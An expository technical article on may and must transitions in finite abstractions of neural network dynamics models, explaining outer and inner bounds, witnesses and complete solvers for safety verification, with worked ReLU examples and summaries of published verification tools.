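# May and Must Transitions in Finite Abstractions of Neural Dynamics Models

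## Neural dynamics models, cells and the safety question

A neural dynamics model is a neural network trained to predict a system's state one time step ahead from its current state, for example a car's speed and its distance to an obstacle. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a predicted future of any length. Engineers may want to know whether any of these futures ends in a crash, but they cannot check them one by one because there are infinitely many starting states. They often use a finite abstraction of the network instead, which divides the states into finitely many regions, called cells, and records which cells can follow which. A may transition is a step between cells that the analysis could not rule out, and a must transition is one that the analysis guarantees. May transitions are used to prove that a system is safe, and must transitions to prove that it is unsafe.

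In *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024) write the general form of such a model as x(k+1) = Φ(x(k), u(k)), where k counts time steps, Φ is the trained network, x(k) is the state and u(k) is an outside input such as a steering command. They assume that Φ applies only inside a working zone, the region that the training samples cover. In their example, the network learns the movements of human handwriting. When a fixed controller computes the input from the state, the model simplifies to a single function f of the state, x(k+1) = f(x(k)).

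Machine learning researchers usually speak of a world model when an agent uses such predictions to decide what to do. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by its function, which is to build an internal state from past observations and actions and predict what will follow from a given next action. An agent can use it to compare plans, learn from imagined experience, or evaluate a candidate policy before deployment. The function f is the simplest case, because it takes the state as fully known and returns a single next state, whereas many world models return a probability distribution.

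### What a safety property asks

A trajectory is the sequence of states x₀, f(x₀), f(f(x₀)) and so on from a starting state x₀. A safety property is defined by two sets of states, the initial states and the unsafe states. It requires that no trajectory starting in the initial set is in the unsafe set after any number of steps k ≥ 0. Engineers also write richer requirements, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle, in temporal logics (formal languages for statements about sequences of events). Safety alone is enough to show how may and must transitions work.

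People want proofs about a learned model because good predictions do not by themselves make it safe to act on. Wang and colleagues point out that small errors can accumulate over an imagined trajectory, and that a planner searching for good outcomes can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that aircraft and nuclear plants must pass rigorous certification. They argue that AI systems carrying comparable risks should meet standards at least as strict, and that testing alone cannot show that they do. Their proposal combines a world model, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They argue that when an environment is too complex for engineers to model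 by hand, machine learning or another automatic method has to supply the world model. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, explains that reinforcement learning works in large, messy domains but gives no guarantees, while the methods that construct provably correct controllers need an explicit, finite model of the environment. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this problem through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) widened the programme's tools beyond the control of physical systems, but Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), still includes systems with neural components among those the programme aims to model formally.

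Such a proof about the model applies to the world only as far as the model is faithful. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law is at level 4. Without further evidence, a neural dynamics model belongs near the bottom of that scale.

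In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a car that brakes automatically for a stationary obstacle. They replaced the camera with a learned model that uses the car's distance and speed to generate the image the braking controller would see under a range of environmental conditions. Ordinary equations of motion model the car's movement. They divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into a grid of 10,000 cells. With colour images, they verified 4,677 cells, meaning that every trajectory from those cells is safe. They falsified another 3,498 by finding at least one unsafe trajectory from each. The remaining 1,825 were unresolved, including 1,822 that they had not yet analysed. They acknowledge that the results hold for the system with the learned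 camera, and that no formal guarantee links that camera to a real one.

### Transition systems, cells and paths

A transition system consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and a relation that specifies which states can follow which. A neural dynamics model is a transition system with infinitely many states, each with exactly one successor. The finite abstraction is also a transition system, but its states are cells, which do not overlap and together cover the model's state space. A cell can have several successors because the states inside it may step to different cells. A path is a sequence of cells in which each cell is a successor of the one before.

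The image f(C) of a cell C is the set of all next states of the states in C. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) defines an abstraction as conservative if its cells cover every state and if, for each cell C, the cells listed as successors of C together contain f(C). The list may also include cells that no state in C reaches in one step.

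A model checker is a program that explores a transition system exhaustively and decides whether a property holds. To check safety, it starts with the initial cells, adds their successors in repeated rounds, and stops when a round adds nothing new. With N cells this takes at most N rounds, even though the paths are infinite. If none of the collected cells overlaps the unsafe set, no path reaches that set. No comparable procedure exists for individual states, because even the interval from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many of them, and each one starts an infinite trajectory.

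A finite abstraction can need a very large number of cells. Peper and colleagues use a unicycle as their running example. Its state consists of two coordinates and a heading, so dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells. The same resolution in ten dimensions would give ten billion. Cells therefore tend to be coarse, and coarse cells lose information.

### Two small networks

Two networks with one input and three neurons each are enough to show what gets lost. Both use the function relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise:

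f(x) = 0.5 + relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1) + 4 relu(x − 1.5)

g(x) = 0.5 + relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1) + 4 relu(x − 1.2)

The states are the numbers x ≥ 0. The initial cell is A = [0, 1) and the next cell is B = [1, 2). Every state in U = [2, ∞) is unsafe. The networks f and g differ only in the point at which the last neuron switches on, which is 1.5 in f and 1.2 in g.

Each neuron changes the slope of the graph where it switches on. The slope is 1 at first, falls to 1 − 2 = −1 at x = 1, and rises to −1 + 4 = 3 at the last kink. So both networks compute x + 0.5 on A. On B they compute 2.5 − x up to the last kink, and beyond it f computes 3x − 3.5 while g computes 3x − 2.3. Each network is smallest on B at its last kink, where f(1.5) = 1 and g(1.2) = 1.3. Both are largest near the right-hand end of B, where f approaches 2.5 and g approaches 3.7.

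| Cell | Slope of f | Exact image under f | Slope of g | Exact image under g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = [0, 1) | 1 | [0.5, 1.5) | 1 | [0.5, 1.5) |
| B = [1, 2) | −1 up to 1.5, then 3 | [1, 2.5) | −1 up to 1.2, then 3 | [1.3, 3.7) |
| U = [2, ∞) | 3 | [2.5, ∞) | 3 | [3.7, ∞) |

The network f is safe. From any state in A, the next state is either in A or between 1 and 1.5. On [1, 1.5], f computes 2.5 − x, which maps the interval onto itself, so a trajectory that starts in A never exceeds 1.5. The network g is unsafe. Starting from 0, it produces 0.5, 1, 1.5 and then 2.2. Every trajectory of g that starts in A enters the unsafe set within five steps.

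### What overestimates and tests can each show

A conservative abstraction can prove safety because it overestimates behaviour. If a trajectory is at a state in cell C, its next state lies in f(C), and therefore in one of the listed successors of C. By induction, every trajectory follows some path of cells. So if no path from an initial cell reaches an unsafe cell, no trajectory that starts in an initial cell reaches one either.

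The converse fails, because a path to U in the graph does not imply that a real trajectory reaches U. The graph has three cells, A, B and U, with an edge from each cell to every cell that its exact image meets. For f, the image of A meets A and B, the image of B meets B and U, and the image of U stays in U. The same is true for g, so a model checker given only this graph cannot tell the safe network f from the unsafe network g. Under g, real trajectories follow the path A, B, U. Under f, some states of A step into B and some states of B step into U, but those states of B start at 11/6, or about 1.83, and no trajectory from A gets that far. The false alarm arises because B groups together states that behave differently, not because of arithmetic error, since the images are exact.

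Testing has the opposite limit. A tester runs the network itself, so any violation found is real. The four steps from 0 to 2.2 show that g is unsafe, without any need for an abstraction. But a run without a violation covers only one starting state for a limited time. A test of g that starts at 0.2 and stops after four steps ends at 1.6 without a violation, but the fifth step reaches 2.5. For f, any number of runs without a violation would still leave states in A untested. Random testing can also miss rare failures. If the failing states make up one ten-thousandth of the initial set, a thousand random tests will miss all of them about nine times in ten. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that evaluators examined ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its public release.

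Software engineers met the same division earlier. In *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, Godefroid contrasts systematic testing of real code with automatic abstraction. Testing produces sound counterexamples but cannot cover a large system, while abstraction can prove a program correct but also reports errors that cannot occur in the program. He proposes a richer abstract model that uses two kinds of transition to record what is true, false or still unknown about the concrete system, so that both its proofs and its counterexamples hold.

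### Where the two kinds of transition come from

The pairing goes back to *A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988), which introduced it for writing specifications. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) explains that a specification with only one kind of transition cannot separate required behaviour from permitted behaviour. It gives the example of a sensor system with two specifications, one describing how the system answers requests and the other requiring it to log every reading. No system can match both exactly. Larsen and Thomsen's modal transition systems have one set of required transitions and one set of allowed transitions, and everything required is also allowed. The request specification can then allow logging without requiring it, so a single system can satisfy both. In 1996 Dams independently developed a version without the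 rule that required transitions must also be allowed, and used it for abstractions of programs. There the two sets describe an existing system instead of prescribing a future one. For a neural dynamics model, the allowed transitions are the steps between cells that nobody has excluded, and the required ones are the steps that a proof guarantees.

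## May transitions and witnessed transitions

The edges between A, B and U came from exact images, which are easy to work out for three neurons. For a large network, finding the exact image of a cell usually takes too much computation. A verifier, a program that proves statements about a network, instead computes an outer bound Out(C) for each cell C. The outer bound is a simple set, such as a box, that provably contains every next state reachable from the cell, so f(C) ⊆ Out(C). The abstraction has a may transition from C to D exactly when Out(C) and D overlap.

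A may transition from C to D does not prove that any state of C steps into D, since the bound Out(C) may just be loose. A missing edge does prove that no state of C steps into D, because Out(C) contains f(C), and if Out(C) has no point in common with D, neither does f(C). When a model checker finds no path to the unsafe cells, the safety proof depends on these missing edges. A spurious edge can therefore prevent a safety proof but cannot produce a false one, while omitting a real edge can. Peper and colleagues count omitted transitions among the four mistakes that inexperienced model builders typically make.

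In their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) call an abstraction sound if success on it carries over to the original system, and complete if failure also carries over. An abstraction built from may transitions is sound but generally not complete.

One outer bound on each cell's image is enough to find all the may transitions. With 1,000 cells there are a million ordered pairs, but the verifier only has to bound 1,000 images and look up which cells each bound touches.

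### Two bounds for cell B

The simplest way to get an outer bound is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the computation by the range of values it can take. Take the safe network f on cell B, with the right-hand end included for convenience, so that x runs from 1 to 2. Then relu(x) lies between 1 and 2, relu(x − 1) between 0 and 1, and relu(x − 1.5) between 0 and 0.5. The second neuron has a negative weight, so the lower limit uses its largest value and the upper limit its smallest:

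lower limit: 0.5 + 1 − 2 · 1 + 4 · 0 = −0.5

upper limit: 0.5 + 2 − 2 · 0 + 4 · 0.5 = 4.5

The exact image of B is [1, 2.5), so the bound [−0.5, 4.5] is more than three times as wide as it needs to be. The bound overlaps all three cells, so B has an edge to A even though no state in B maps into A. The error comes from treating the neurons as independent. The lower limit combines relu(x) = 1, which requires x = 1, with relu(x − 1) = 1, which requires x = 2.

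Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x in the formula until the end. On B the first two neurons are always switched on, so relu(x) = x and relu(x − 1) = x − 1. Together with the constant they contribute 2.5 − x. Only the third neuron switches inside the cell. For any slope a between 0 and 1, relu(z) ≥ a·z, because the right-hand side is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Choosing a = 0.25 gives

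f(x) ≥ 2.5 − x + 4 · 0.25 · (x − 1.5) = 2.5 − x + x − 1.5 = 1

The terms in x cancel, leaving a lower limit of 1, which is also the true minimum. Every state in A is below 1, so the edge from B to A disappears.

Whether the spurious edge is removed depends on the slope a. With a = 0 the lower bound is 2.5 − x, which falls to 0.5 at x = 2. With a = 1 it is 3x − 3.5, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1. In general the lower limit is the smaller of 1.5 − 2a and 0.5 + 2a. These are equal at a = 0.25, where the limit is exactly 1. Every other slope gives a limit below 1 and leaves the edge in place, which is why some verifiers optimise the slopes instead of fixing them in advance. Even at a = 0.25, a rounding error that lowered the limit would bring the edge back.

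For the upper limit, the verifier can bound the third neuron by the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph on B. This gives relu(x − 1.5) ≤ 0.5(x − 1), hence f(x) ≤ x + 0.5 ≤ 2.5. The new outer bound [1, 2.5] overlaps B and U. The bound is this tight because only one neuron switches inside the cell. In a deep network many neurons switch, and looseness in one layer's bounds carries over to the next layer's.

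Removing the edge proves that none of the infinitely many trajectories of f that leave A ever returns, because next states from U are at least 2.5 and so U has no edge to A either. But the path A, B, U is still in the graph, so the removal does not prove f safe.

When the state has several variables, the shape of the bound also matters. Peper and colleagues describe two conservative constructions. One is an axis-aligned box, defined by the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, and the other is a tighter polytope, which can have slanted sides. If the image of a cell is a diagonal line across a ten-by-ten block of cells, it may meet only ten of them, but its bounding box meets all hundred and so adds ninety spurious edges.

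### Finding witnesses

A transition from C to D is witnessed if someone has found a concrete state x in C, called the witness, with f(x) in D. The state 0.8 lies in A and steps to 1.3 under f, so it witnesses the edge from A to B. The state 1.9 lies in B and steps to 2.2, so it witnesses the edge from B to U. Anyone can check a witness by running the network once, so it does not matter whether it came from a guess or a sophisticated tool. These two witnesses do not form a trajectory, because the first steps to 1.3 and the second starts from 1.9.

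The easiest method is to draw random states from a cell, run the network on each and note where the next states land. Suppose a fraction p of the cell takes a given edge. A state drawn uniformly from the cell misses that part with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that N of them all miss it is

(1 − p)^N

For the edge from B to U under f, the states that take it run from 11/6 to 2, so p = 1/6. Ten samples miss the edge about 16% of the time, and 26 samples bring the chance below 1%. Rarer edges need far more:

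| Fraction p of the cell that takes the edge | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Chance that 1,000 samples miss it | Samples needed for a chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | about 1 in 80 million | practically zero | 26 |
| 1/100 | 36.6% | 0.004% | 459 |
| 1/1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 4,603 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | about 4.6 million |

If a small fraction p of the states in a cell take an edge, about 4.6/p uniform random samples from the cell are needed to reduce the chance of missing the edge to 1%. Small fractions are common when the state has many variables. For example, if states take an edge only when each of six coordinates lies in the top tenth of its range, p is one in a million.

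The formula also shows why an engineer should not delete an edge just because sampling has not found it. The value of p is unknown and may be tiny but nonzero. Peper and colleagues include a sampling-based construction, but its coverage guarantee is statistical rather than exhaustive.

Gradient-based search uses the network's slopes to move towards the target cell. To look for an edge from B to U, it starts somewhere in B and repeatedly moves x a little in the direction that increases f(x). From any start above 1.5, the slope is 3, so x increases until it passes 11/6 and the search succeeds. From a start below 1.5, the slope is −1, so x decreases and the search stops at x = 1, where f(1) = 1.5. Half the starting points therefore lead to a witness, compared with one sixth of random samples. Ten random starts all fail about 0.1% of the time, compared with 16% for ten random samples, but each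 start takes several runs of the network.

A failed search does not prove that an edge is absent. A search for an edge from B to A, which tries to push f(x) below 1, ends near x = 1.5 from every start without succeeding. This might suggest that the edge does not exist, but proving it requires the linear bound.

Every step of a simulated trajectory witnesses an edge. Under the unsafe network g, the trajectory 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.2 witnesses the edges A to A, A to B, B to B and B to U. Under f, no simulation that starts in A witnesses the edge from B to U, because those trajectories never exceed 1.5. Sampling B directly does find this edge, because sampling a cell can pick states that no trajectory from the initial states reaches.

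Bounds can narrow a search for safety violations. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses them this way for control software that runs a physical system. One neural network predicts the system's next state, and a second scores how well a run meets the safety requirement. The tool groups runs by the branches the software takes and bounds the score of each group. It then labels each group safe, unsafe or uncertain, discards the safe groups, and searches for concrete violations only in the rest. The authors report that this sped up the search by as much as 98.27% on a water tank and a car engine.

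### Excluded, witnessed and undecided edges

Outer bounds and witnesses together give every pair of cells one of three statuses. The edge from C to D is excluded if the outer bound on the successors of C does not intersect D, witnessed if a known state in C steps into D, and undecided otherwise. An undecided edge is a may transition without a witness, so it could be real or spurious.

For the safe network f, the methods above settle all nine pairs:

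| Edge | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 steps to 0.5 | witnessed |
| A to B | 0.8 steps to 1.3 | witnessed |
| A to U | outer bound of A is [0.5, 1.5] | excluded |
| B to A | interval bound [−0.5, 4.5] overlaps A | undecided |
| B to A, with slope 0.25 | outer bound of B is [1, 2.5] | excluded |
| B to B | 1.2 steps to 1.3 | witnessed |
| B to U | 1.9 steps to 2.2 | witnessed |
| U to A and U to B | next states from U are at least 2.5 | excluded |
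| U to U | 2 steps to 2.5 | witnessed |

An edge's status describes what the engineer knows, so it can change while the network stays the same. More work can turn an undecided edge into an excluded or witnessed one, but it cannot reverse either result. The engineer can also use samples to check the outer bounds. If a sampled next state falls outside the outer bound of its cell, the verifier or the code around it contains an error.

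The model checker must treat an undecided edge as possible when proving safety and cannot use it as evidence of a violation. How many edges stay undecided depends on the network, the cells and the computing time available.

### Complete solvers

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies (2026)* defines the general problem as deciding whether a set of inputs X contains an x with f(x) in a given set of outputs Y. If it does, the verifier returns such an x as a counterexample. When X is C and Y is D, the counterexample is a witness for the edge from C to D. A complete solver can settle any edge given enough time, because it always ends with either such an x or a proof that none exists.

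Such a solver can work by splitting into cases. A neuron that uses relu is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input. Once the solver has fixed which neurons are on, the network is a linear function and the question becomes a set of linear inequalities. For the edge from B to A under f, only the third neuron leaves a choice:

- If it is off, then x ≤ 1.5 and f(x) = 2.5 − x. A next state below 1 would need x > 1.5, which is a contradiction.
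- If it is on, then x ≥ 1.5 and f(x) = 3x − 3.5. A next state below 1 would need x < 1.5, again a contradiction.

Both cases fail, so the edge does not exist. For the edge from B to U, the first case also fails, because 2.5 − x ≥ 2 requires x ≤ 0.5. The second case requires 3x − 3.5 ≥ 2, which holds for x ≥ 11/6, and the solver returns one of those states as a witness.

Deciding an edge is difficult because k neurons that can switch inside the cell give up to 2^k combinations to check, which is more than a million for k = 20. Solvers use bounds to discard most of them early, but the worst case is still exponential in k. If a solver runs out of time, the edge stays undecided and remains in the graph as a may transition, so safety proofs remain valid.

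It therefore makes sense to start with the methods that need the least compute. An outer bound removes most pairs, a few samples or a gradient search confirms many of the remaining edges, and the solver checks only the pairs still undecided.

A state returned by a solver may also satisfy only an approximation of the original query. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for proving that a network stays within a fixed error of the equations it approximates. The method uses Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks, and replaces the equations in each region with a linear approximation plus a margin for its error. If Marabou finds no violation, the proof holds for the whole region. If it returns a state, that state may violate the limit only under the linear approximation, so the method evaluates the original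 equations there. If the error is within the limit, the method splits the region and tries again. Similarly, a state that solves a simplified query about an edge counts as a witness only after evaluating the real network confirms that it maps the state into the target cell.

### Edges computed for trained networks

Yang and colleagues used outer bounds to build their 2024 abstraction of handwriting models, each a network with 20 ReLU neurons. They split cells in half wherever this separated the sample data well enough, so regions with more data received smaller cells. This produced 28 cells for one handwritten shape and 27 for another. They used a verification toolbox to bound the next states from each cell, then added an edge to every cell the bound overlapped, including the original cell.

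They then used the graphs in two ways that may transitions do not support. Two of the three properties they report as true require that some trajectory with a certain behaviour exists, which a path of may transitions does not establish. They also removed some edges from a cell to itself, reasoning that a short time step alone can produce such a loop even though every trajectory soon leaves the cell. They chose which loops to remove using a threshold on how long sampled trajectories stayed in the cell.

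For example, the graph for the network f needs the loop from A to A because f maps 0 to 0.5, which is still in A. Every trajectory that starts in A leaves it within two steps, but removing the loop for that reason would make the graph appear to prove that every state of A moves into B in one step. Peper and colleagues list this kind of pruning without a certificate as another of their four typical mistakes.

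A group at Saarland University has gone furthest in using complete solvers for individual edges. Its networks are policies, which choose an action in each state, and known rules determine what the action does. The network therefore determines only part of each step, but the question about each edge is the same. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) puts states in the same cell if they satisfy the same predicates, which are linear conditions such as x ≤ y. There is an edge from cell C to cell D if and only if, in some state in C, the policy chooses an action that can lead into D.

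They used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, to answer this question. Each neuron adds a constraint with two cases. With a general-purpose solver alone, the method almost never finished. Their state variables are whole numbers, so they first let Marabou treat them as real numbers. If no real-valued solution exists, no whole-number solution exists either, and they exclude the edge. If Marabou returns whole numbers, they have a witness. If it returns a value such as 2.4 for some variable, the search branches into one case where the variable is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3.

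They tested policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons on a racing game, block stacking, a sliding-tile puzzle and a transport task, with limits of twelve hours and four gigabytes of memory. Finding the exact edges took only slightly longer than stopping after Marabou's relaxed answer, which can leave spurious edges. Very coarse cells often took a lot of computation, because the solver had to analyze the network over a large region. In the tile puzzle they proved 4,839 of 4,900 initial cells safe. In block stacking they proved all of them safe once the predicates captured everything except the cost of moves. In the racing game they proved none safe until every cell contained one state. Every edge in those coarser graphs was real, so the failures came from grouping different states together, as with cell B of the network f.

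They also compared the method with bounded model checking, which uses the solver to search for a whole unsafe path of a given length. That query contains a copy of the network for every step, while a query about one edge needs only one copy. Bounded model checking found short unsafe paths where they existed, but for the eight-block policies it ran out of time without getting past five steps.

The choice of predicates was still manual. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), automated it by adding predicates whenever the abstraction produced a false alarm. They also reused earlier results about edges. After a cell splits, an excluded edge stays excluded for every part of the cell, but a witness confirms the edge only from the part that contains the witness to the part that contains its next state. If B were split at 1.5, the witness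 1.9 would confirm the edge to U from the upper half, but the edge from the lower half would still need checking.

The new tool proved 14 of 27 combinations of task and policy safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 unresolved. nuXmv, a general model checker, proved none of them safe when given encodings of the policies. On three of the six unsafe combinations, however, at least one of nuXmv's methods was faster than the new tool, so the advantage of working edge by edge lay mainly in proving safety.

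Even an exact set of edges can give a misleading result if the abstraction models the policy's behaviour wrongly. In the earlier work, a policy could choose an action that was impossible in the current state, which stopped the run. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, point out that a policy may then count as safe merely because it stalls. When they restricted the choice to possible actions, one tile-puzzle policy that had counted as safe turned out to be unsafe. The restriction makes each edge harder to decide because the solver must also work out which actions are possible. Simplifying the constraints recovered much of the lost speed, and the time for one small block-stacking case fell from 8,550 seconds to 17.

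The same approach works with other kinds of policy. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* replaces Marabou with Veritas, a tool for models made of many decision trees. Veritas accepts only bounds on individual variables, so the method encodes more general conditions as extra trees. For policies that choose actions at random, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action over a whole cell.

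Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, bound the probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state when actions have random outcomes. The abstraction gives an upper limit because it includes every possible behaviour. Unsafe paths that the solver has confirmed as real give a lower limit. For one policy that stacks four blocks, their tool placed the worst-case probability between 0.37 and 0.41 in 18 seconds. It finished on 16 of 32 test cases. On several of the others, the limits were still 0.1 and 1 when time or memory ran out.

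## Must transitions and how to certify them for a network

A witness shows only that one state takes the step. For example, the state 1.9 is a witness for the edge from B to U under the safe network f, but most states in B step back into B. A must transition guarantees something about every state of a cell. It has three forms. The first covers every state of the starting cell and has one target cell, the second does the same with several target cells when one is not enough, and the third covers every state of the cell where the step ends.

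### Total, onto and set-valued transitions

A total must transition from C to D means that every state of C has its next state in D. An onto must transition from C to D means that every state of D is the next state of some state of C. A set-valued must transition from C to cells D₁, …, Dₖ means that every state of C has its next state in one of those cells. Researchers write must+ for total, must− for onto and hyper-must for set-valued transitions.

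The definitions also make sense for systems in which a state can have several next states. A network returns exactly one, so each definition becomes a comparison between the image f(C) and the target:

| Transition from C | In quantifiers | As a comparison of sets |
|---|---|---|
| witnessed, to D | there is an x in C with f(x) in D | f(C) and D overlap |
| total must, to D | for every x in C, f(x) is in D | f(C) ⊆ D |
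| onto must, to D | for every y in D there is an x in C with f(x) = y | D ⊆ f(C) |
| set-valued must, to D₁, …, Dₖ | for every x in C there is an i with f(x) in Dᵢ | f(C) ⊆ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₖ |

Every cell contains at least one state, so a total or onto edge always has a witness. But neither property implies the other. *Abstraction for Falsification* (Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh, 2005) gives an example of an edge that is onto but not total. The program is the single assignment x := x − 3, and the predicate x > 6 divides the numbers into two cells. The edge from the upper cell to itself is not total, because 7, 8 and 9 step to 4, 5 and 6. It is onto, because any number y above 6 is reached from y + 3, which is also above 6.

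An abstraction with only may and total must transitions has to record that edge as possible rather than guaranteed. Ball and colleagues added onto transitions to find errors, which requires only that some concrete state exhibits the error. For a single step, a witness would also suffice. The stronger conditions matter when several steps have to form one trajectory.

The definition also allows an abstraction to leave out must edges, but not may edges. Leaving out a must edge can prevent the abstraction from refuting a false property. Every must edge that is included needs a proof, because a false one can lead to the refutation of a property that holds.

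In the graph of f, the edge from B to itself is onto but not total, since f(B) = [1, 2.5) contains all of B and extends into U. The edge from U to itself is total but not onto, since no state of U steps below 2.5. The edge from A to B is neither, because the image [0.5, 1.5) is partly outside B and covers only half of it. If the interval [1, 1.5] were a cell, its edge to itself would be both onto and total, because f maps the interval exactly onto itself. Under the unsafe network g, the edge from B to itself is not onto, since no state of B steps below 1.3. This is the first difference between the two graphs, but it is not enough to tell which network is safe.

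### Certifying a total must transition

To certify that the edge from C to D is total, a verifier computes Out(C), the same outer bound used to exclude edges, and checks that it lies inside D. If it does, then f(C) ⊆ D, because f(C) ⊆ Out(C).

A sample can refute such an edge but cannot certify it. The step from 1.9 to 2.2 proves that the edge from B to itself is not total under f. Samples that stay inside B do not rule out that states between them leave it.

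A loose bound can fail to certify a total edge. For the interval [1, 1.5], interval arithmetic gives the bound [0.5, 2], which is too wide to certify the edge from the interval to itself. Keeping x in the formula gives 2.5 − x, because no neuron switches inside the interval, and the bound shrinks to [1, 1.5]. When no easily computed bound is tight enough, a complete solver can search for a state of C whose next state lies outside D. If D is a box with d coordinates, this takes up to 2d queries, one for each side through which the image could leave. The edge is total exactly when the solver finds no such state in any query.

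Total edges are rare because a cell's whole image has to fit into one cell. A network that shifts every state by half a cell has none, since each image straddles a boundary. A contracting network may also have few. If it halves all distances and the images fall at random relative to a regular grid, an image fits between two neighbouring grid lines with probability 1/2 in each coordinate. With six coordinates, only about one cell in 64 has a total edge.

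### The successor list is already a guarantee

Set-valued must transitions require no extra computation. The cells that Out(C) overlaps contain f(C) between them, so the full list of may successors of C is already a set-valued must transition. If Out(C) extends beyond the model's working zone, the list also needs a cell that represents everything outside it.

For f, the bounds give A → {A, B}, B → {B, U} and U → {U}. The looser interval bound for B gives B → {A, B, U}, which is true but useless because it includes the entire state space. A set-valued edge can list a cell that receives no step, as this one does with A, which no state of B steps to. If every cell on a list has a witness, the list is as short as it can be.

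Shoham and Grumberg's *3-Valued Abstraction* gives the general rules for systems whose states can have several next states. A set-valued must transition requires that each state of C have at least one next state in the listed cells. A set-valued may transition requires that all next states of each state lie in the listed cells. For a network, the two requirements are equivalent, so a single list can serve both purposes.

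Set-valued transitions can take a lot of computation. N cells have 2ᴺ − 1 non-empty subsets, more than a million for N = 20, and a starting cell can have many valid lists, none of which contains another. Shoham and Grumberg avoid computing them all by testing lists during model checking, when the property requires one, and their algorithm remains quadratic in the number of cells. A deterministic network with non-overlapping cells doesn't have this problem, because a list is valid exactly when it includes every cell that f(C) meets. There is therefore one shortest list, and every other valid list adds cells to it.

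Earlier results show that a property can hold in the real system even though no finite abstraction with only ordinary must edges can establish it. Splitting a target cell can also remove a total edge, while the set-valued edge to both halves remains. Shoham and Grumberg prove that when cells do not overlap, exact may edges and exact set-valued must edges together give all the precision that the choice of cells allows.

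### Proving that an image covers a cell

To prove that an edge from C to D is onto, the verifier must show that D ⊆ f(C). This requires an inner bound, a set In(C) that lies entirely within the image f(C). If D ⊆ In(C), the edge is onto. An outer bound can only show that an edge is not onto, because it may contain points that the network never reaches. For example, the outer bound [0.5, 1.5] for A does not reach 1.8, so the edge from A to B is not onto.

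Samples alone do not give an inner bound that covers a cell. A thousand samples can confirm that the network reaches a thousand points of D at most, and D contains infinitely many. A function with jumps could take a thousand evenly spaced values and none of the values between them.

ReLU networks are continuous, so with one output, two samples are enough to prove that the edge from B to itself is onto. The function f maps 1.5 to 1 and 1.9 to 2.2. By the intermediate value theorem, f(x) takes every value from 1 to 2.2 as x moves from 1.5 to 1.9, so the image of B contains all of B.

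This argument fails with two outputs. If both outputs depend on only one of the inputs, the network maps a square cell to a curve, which can pass through all four corners of D and still cover none of its area. The Poincaré–Miranda theorem, which extends the intermediate value theorem to several dimensions, requires conditions on whole sides of the cell. For rectangles C and D, f(C) covers D if the first output is at or below D's left edge everywhere on the left side of C and at or above D's right edge everywhere on the right side, and the second output meets the matching conditions for bottom and top. A verifier can check these conditions with one outer bound for each side of C. Because the test is sensitive to orientation, it fails for a network that rotates the cell by 45 degrees, unless the engineer changes coordinates first.

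Another approach uses the network's linear pieces, the regions on which the same neurons are on. A ReLU network maps each piece of a cell to a polytope, so the cell's image is a union of polytopes. *UR4NNV* (2024) starts from this fact. Each polytope is an inner bound by itself, so a tool can compute some and skip the rest. On B, the piece from 1.5 to 2 has the image [1, 2.5), which already covers B, so the piece from 1 to 1.5 is unnecessary. If no single polytope covers D, the tool has to subtract the polytopes from D and check that nothing is left. A piece that the network flattens to a lower dimension contributes no volume. *UR4NNV* uses inner regions to refute properties, which requires only one point outside the permitted outputs. An onto edge requires the inner regions to cover the entire target.

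### Inner bounds from slopes

For smooth networks, the slope of the function gives an inner bound and an outer bound together. Take a cell C with centre c and radius r, and suppose that the slope of f is continuous and that its absolute value lies between m and M throughout C. Then

[f(c) − m·r, f(c) + m·r] ⊆ f(C) ⊆ [f(c) − M·r, f(c) + M·r]

The outer bound holds because f cannot change by more than M·r between the centre and an end. The inner bound holds because a continuous slope that is never zero keeps its sign, so f rises or falls by at least m·r on each side of the centre and takes every value in between. With several inputs, each bound uses the sum of the inputs' products of slope and radius.

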